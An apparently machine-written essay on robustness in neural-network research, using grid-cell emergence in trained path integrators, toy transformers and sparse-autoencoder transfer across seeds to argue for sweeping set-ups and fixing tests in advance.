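In modular addition, the relation between input and output phases holds for new architectures as well as new seeds. Testing new architectures matters because a new seed changes only a run's random choices. If the pattern comes from a learning rate, optimiser or output format that every run shares, it will appear with every seed, and comparing seeds won't show the cause.

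Suppose the invented network's mean phase varies with a spread of $s$ between seeds and $\tau$ between reasonable set-ups. If a researcher trains $n$ seeds in each of $k$ set-ups, the overall mean will typically miss the true average over all such set-ups by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{s^2}{kn}}$$

With $\tau=0.15$ and $s=0.1$, a single run has an error of 0.18. Twenty runs reduce it only to 0.15 if they are twenty seeds in one set-up, but to 0.05 if they are two seeds in each of ten set-ups.

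### Hexagons in brains and in networks

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian medial entorhinal cortex. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many points on the floor, which form a regular lattice where every point has six equally distant neighbours. Experiments link grid cells to path integration, the tracking of position by adding up one's own movements.

In 2018, two groups reported similar patterns in trained networks. In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained 100 interconnected units to compute an animal's coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units became active at positions that formed a lattice, and they suggested that grid cells may be a natural solution for representing space efficiently. In *Nature*, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns from a more complex network.

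Cueva and Wei varied the shape of the arena, and the pattern changed with it. Square arenas tended to produce rectangular lattices, while triangular and hexagonal arenas produced lattices closer to those in brains. Cueva and Wei noted that real grid cells often fire in hexagonal patterns even in square enclosures, and they proposed testing rats raised only in square enclosures.

Two training settings also affected the pattern. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) trained a network like Banino's with a high or low learning rate and strict or loose gradient clipping, which limits how far one batch of data can move the parameters. Only the low rate with strict clipping produced hexagons. Four-sided patterns appeared at the higher rate and became widespread when Li and colleagues also removed the clipping. Neither setting has anything to do with navigation,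 but someone who ran a hundred seeds with only one combination could have mistaken whichever shape appeared for a consequence of the task.

Despite their title, Li and colleagues acknowledge that getting hexagons still takes manual tuning. Their hexagons also need to be compared with noise. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) used a grid score, which is high if a unit's activity map looks similar when rotated by 60°. The units in Banino's network scored no higher than smoothed random maps.

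### More than 11,000 networks

For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser, regularisation, seed and required output. Some networks had to output coordinates, while others had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is near a particular location.

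Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit with a high grid score. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those already known to produce grids, so even this small share probably overstates how often a typical network develops them.

The output format mattered most. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell's response was a narrow bump minus a wider one, making it negative in a ring around its centre, and only for a small range of such shapes. They didn't appear when the response was a simple bell shape or when the network had to produce coordinates.

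A short calculation shows why. If the wider bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency $k$ in the target output is proportional to

$$\left(e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}-c\,e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the width of the narrow bump, and $c$ is the wide bump's total divided by the narrow bump's total.

| Place-cell response | $c$ | Strongest component of the target |
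|---|---|---|
| One bump | 0 | A constant |
| Two bumps of equal height | 4 | A constant |
| Two bumps with equal totals | 1 | Waves about $6.5\sigma$ long |

Only the last target favours a repeating pattern, and the researcher's choice of $\sigma$ sets its scale. With $\sigma=12$ cm, the favoured wavelength is about 78 cm. Grid spacing in the trained networks increased with $\sigma$, so the spacing was not a prediction about brains.

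This detail was easy to miss because, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, three earlier papers with overlapping authors described bumps of equal height, but their code gave the bumps equal totals. Networks trained on the version in the text developed no grids. Networks whose place cells had several fields of different sizes, as many real place cells do, tracked position just as accurately but also developed no grids.

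### A theory of when grids should appear

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains much of this. A network's hidden units have to reproduce the place-cell activity through one layer of weights, and they do so most efficiently by representing its strongest waves. Waves of the favoured length are about equally strong in every direction, so many combinations work equally well. If the hidden units' activity can't be negative, the best combination is three waves at 60° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

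| Place-cell response | Can hidden activity be negative? | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, without negative surroundings | Yes | Square |
| With negative surroundings | Yes | Irregular |
| With negative surroundings | No | Hexagonal |

They found these patterns in three architectures, one of which had no movement to track. Hexagons therefore don't require path integration.

Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues replied to the 2022 sweep that their theory already accounted for its results. The reply has some force, since the theory does predict that simple bumps won't give hexagons, and the 2023 paper's summary calls both non-negative activity and negative surroundings essential. But it also changes the original claim, because it attributes the hexagons mainly to the output the researcher chose, not to the task of tracking position.

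The theory is also less reliable than it looks in the table. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks in the region where the theory allows grids, using two bumps with adjustable heights. Only one network did at least as well as the equal-totals target, and two runs that differed from it only in their seed did poorly. A follow-up, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), found that preventing negative activity raised scores for square patterns even more than for hexagonal ones.

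One disagreement was over how much the width of the bumps matters. The 2022 sweep covered widths from 8 to 20 cm and found that grids disappeared after modest changes. The reply called the result robust but showed only widths from 11 to 13 cm. It also used networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, so Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the wider sweep with 4,096 units and again found that the grids were fragile. A pattern that survives changes within a narrow range can still disappear over a wider one, so a claim of robustness should state the range tested.

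The reply also included new code in which simple bumps did produce lattices, though square ones. That code used a different architecture, with 50% dropout on the relevant units. With less dropout, a lower learning rate or a different optimiser, the lattices disappeared, but the networks tracked position as well as before.

### Where the grid-cell question stands

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the dispute and conclude that path integration does matter, though for a different feature of the pattern, the shared orientation of the lattices. Real grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Models that only encode position can produce hexagonal lattices, but their orientations fall into two groups 30° apart. Adding path integration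 gives the lattices a single orientation.

According to the review, sensitivity to parameters isn't a fatal objection, since the brain could use the right ones, but the choice of output is a more serious problem, because a simple bump fits real place cells better than one with negative surroundings. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, also concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

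Dorrell and Whittington, who have their own model in this debate, argue that the field now largely agrees on three requirements. The code must represent position precisely, support path integration and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. No model yet reproduces all four of the main features they list, which include several modules in one animal and cells that respond to both position and heading.

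Standard trained networks also differ from brains in how they track position. According to Dorrell and Whittington, two studies found that units with striped activity maps seem to track position in these networks, and that the networks can still do so without the grid cells that had attracted attention.

### Equal scores, different algorithms

Networks with and without grids tracked position equally well, so we can't tell from their accuracy how they did it. Two transformers with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters each are a simpler example. Both learned to predict 24-letter strings made of a random six-letter block repeated four times. One had two attention layers, and the other had a single layer modified so that each position's key could include information about the previous letter.

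The table gives their losses. In the last two rows, the string begins with two *different* blocks, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF, and the loss covers only the twelve letters that follow.

| Test | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Strings like those in training | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Different blocks, then the newer one twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |
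| Different blocks, then the older one twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The networks' attention patterns suggest an explanation. To predict a letter, the one-layer network mainly copies the letter six places earlier. The two-layer network skips the most recent letters and copies from further back. In training, every block in a string was the same, so both methods gave the right answer. When the blocks differ, the two-layer network assigns high probability to letters from the older block. Its loss of 6.42 is about twice the 3.26 it would get by guessing evenly among 26 letters.

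The doubled letters show that a good average can also hide a weakness that both networks share. Both have weights that discourage repeating the current letter, which is usually correct but wrong for blocks such as AABBCC. These blocks are valid but rare in training, so failing on them barely affects the average. This failure was visible in the weights before anyone tested for it.

A researcher can find differences like these by looking for inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree. Adding more test strings like those in training would only make the results in the first row of the table more precise.

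Scores that compare networks with brains have the same limitation. Networks trained on the equal-totals target predicted recordings from mouse brains almost as well as recordings from other mice did, even though Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in these networks. They suggest that more varied network activity improves predictions by giving the regression a wider range of signals to combine. In five architectures, more varied activity correlated with better predictions, though they caution that this isn't yet strong evidence.

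### From a toy task to language models

A larger model usually differs in its data, training and architecture as well as its size. It therefore helps to vary these three in small networks first, and then to say which part of the finding should carry over to the larger model.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, did much of this for abrupt learning, in which a network makes little progress for a long time and then suddenly improves. In their main task, a one-layer transformer read 16 numbers, copied the first and then gave the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. During the plateau, it had three notable features:

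- It copied the first number correctly but failed on the sums.
- It repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one.
- Its internal states at different positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.95.

The loss appears to plateau because the network is slow to learn where to attend. Attention to the correct positions increased gradually while the loss was barely falling. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied that attention by ten from the start, the network learned faster and the cosine peaked at about 0.6. Reducing it prolonged the plateau. Starting with fully trained attention and embeddings removed the plateau, but starting with the other trained layers did not. They found similar behaviour with other tasks, more layers and heads, ordinary softmax attention and a different optimiser.

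They then looked for the same signs in Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models whose developers released copies saved during training. Repetition and nearly parallel states both appeared early in training, so neither is limited to toy tasks.

The explanation is harder to carry over to language models. Measuring progress in attention requires knowing which positions the model should attend to, and nobody knows that for ordinary text. Early repetition in a language model could also have a simpler cause. A model that has learned only which words are common will make much the same prediction everywhere, so it will repeat itself if it always chooses its top prediction. This can't be the cause in the toy task, where all the sums are about equally common. Comparing the repeated words with the most frequent words in the training text would help tell the two explanations apart.

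### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

Moving to a larger model gives researchers many chances to redefine success. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to prevent this by setting four numerical thresholds before analysing any network. The small network was a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that checked whether brackets matched. McCann wrote a specification assigning a role to each part of the network, then tested it.

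| What the test compares | Threshold | Same network | Another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Divergence below 0.0001 | Failed, at 1.74 times the limit | – |
| Weights, after alignment | Largest squared error below 0.001 | Passed automatically | Failed, at about 0.5 |
| Effects of replacing components | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically | Failed |
| Losses after ablation | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically | Failed |

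McCann explains that three of the passes are uninformative. The specification came from the trained network's own weights, so the weights had to match. The two correlations were high because the prediction method, integrated gradients, is guaranteed to give the measured effect apart from small numerical errors. An untrained network would pass all three tests against its own weights. The tests on other seeds could fail, and they did, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

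The original plan used a different prediction method, which estimates a component's effect from the gradient at a single point. Its correlations with the measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 for the five seeds. This negative result is useful, and it held in Pythia-70m, a language model with nearly 700 times as many parameters, where the correlation was 0.05. But replacing the method after it failed meant that the threshold of 0.99 no longer tested anything in the original network.

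McCann also replaced the planned specification, and used weight decay instead of the planned regularisation penalty because the penalty made the first threshold unreachable. McCann calls the switch to weight decay the only deviation from the plan, although the paper describes all three changes. A researcher should fix the prediction method and the specification in advance, as well as the threshold, and try the whole test on an explanation known to be wrong, because a threshold that such an explanation passes is useless.

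McCann's main finding was that a sparse autoencoder trained on one network's internal activity worked almost as well on a network trained from a different seed, after a single rotation fitted on one batch of data. Without the rotation, it reconstructed the second network's activity worse than a constant would. This held for the small networks and for nine seeds of Pythia-70m. Networks trained from different seeds therefore seem to contain much the same information in different coordinates, which is another reason not to average raw internal values across runs.

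McCann goes further and describes the rotations as uniformly random. The evidence is that their distance from the identity matrix is very close to $\sqrt{2d}$ for $d$ dimensions, and that their eigenvalues are spread as expected. However, a random shuffle of the coordinates with some signs flipped would have nearly the same distance and spread. The two can be distinguished by their matrix entries, because with 512 dimensions the largest entry in a row, by magnitude, is typically about 0.14 in a random rotation and 1 in a shuffle.

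One result from the small networks did not hold in Pythia. In the small networks, directions that steer one network's behaviour transferred to another cleanly, partially or in reverse, depending on the direction, but in Pythia they all transferred in reverse. This may be due to scale or to shared weights, since the main group of small networks shared the same frozen input and output weights and the Pythia models did not. McCann also trained five small networks without shared weights, and a comparison with those can separate the two effects. Models with ten billion or more parameters remain untested.

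### A practical sweep

For the invented network with wave heads, a researcher could start with these choices:

| Choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Output | The next value as a number, or sorted into bins |
| Learning rate | A third, one and three times the original |
| Optimiser | Adam, or gradient descent with momentum |
| Weight decay | None, or the original amount |
| Spread of starting phases | 0.01, 0.1, or the full circle |
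| Number of heads | 4, 8 or 32 |
| Frequency of the signal | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 per step |

The output format is worth varying first, because it mattered most for grid cells and is easy to mistake for part of the task.

Changing one choice at a time can miss a pattern that depends on two. A researcher who started with Li and colleagues' high learning rate and loose clipping would never find hexagons that way, because hexagons required changing both. The table has 648 combinations, but a random sample of 60 with two seeds each takes 120 runs, or ten hours at five minutes per run.

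The researcher also has to decide in advance what should stay the same. If heads use their phases to predict one step ahead, the best phase equals the signal's frequency. A mean phase of 0.2 should then change when the frequency does, but the two should still match. A phase that remained at 0.2 for every signal would count against the explanation.

A report should state at least how many set-ups the researcher tried, how many learned the task and how many of those showed the pattern. If 45 of 60 set-ups learned the task and nine of those 45 showed the pattern, the rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 34%. That rate depends on which set-ups were eligible, so a breakdown by type of set-up is more informative. If all nine were among the 15 successful set-ups with binned outputs, the overall rate would hide the most important result, that the pattern appeared in 60% of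 those set-ups and in none of the other 30.

The definition of "showing the pattern" must also be fair to networks of different sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately counted a network if even one unit passed, which gives larger networks more chances. If one random unit in 10,000 would pass, a network with 1,024 independent units has about a 10% chance of passing by luck, and one with 4,096 has about a 34% chance. Comparing the share of units that pass with the share in a matched null model avoids this problem.

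If the pattern appears in only some set-ups, the next runs should find which settings it depends on. The researcher can start with a set-up that shows the pattern and change its settings, one by one, to match a set-up that doesn't, until the pattern disappears. A claim such as "the phases match the signal's frequency when the outputs are binned and the learning rate is below 0.001" is narrower, but other researchers can test exactly where it should hold and where it should fail.
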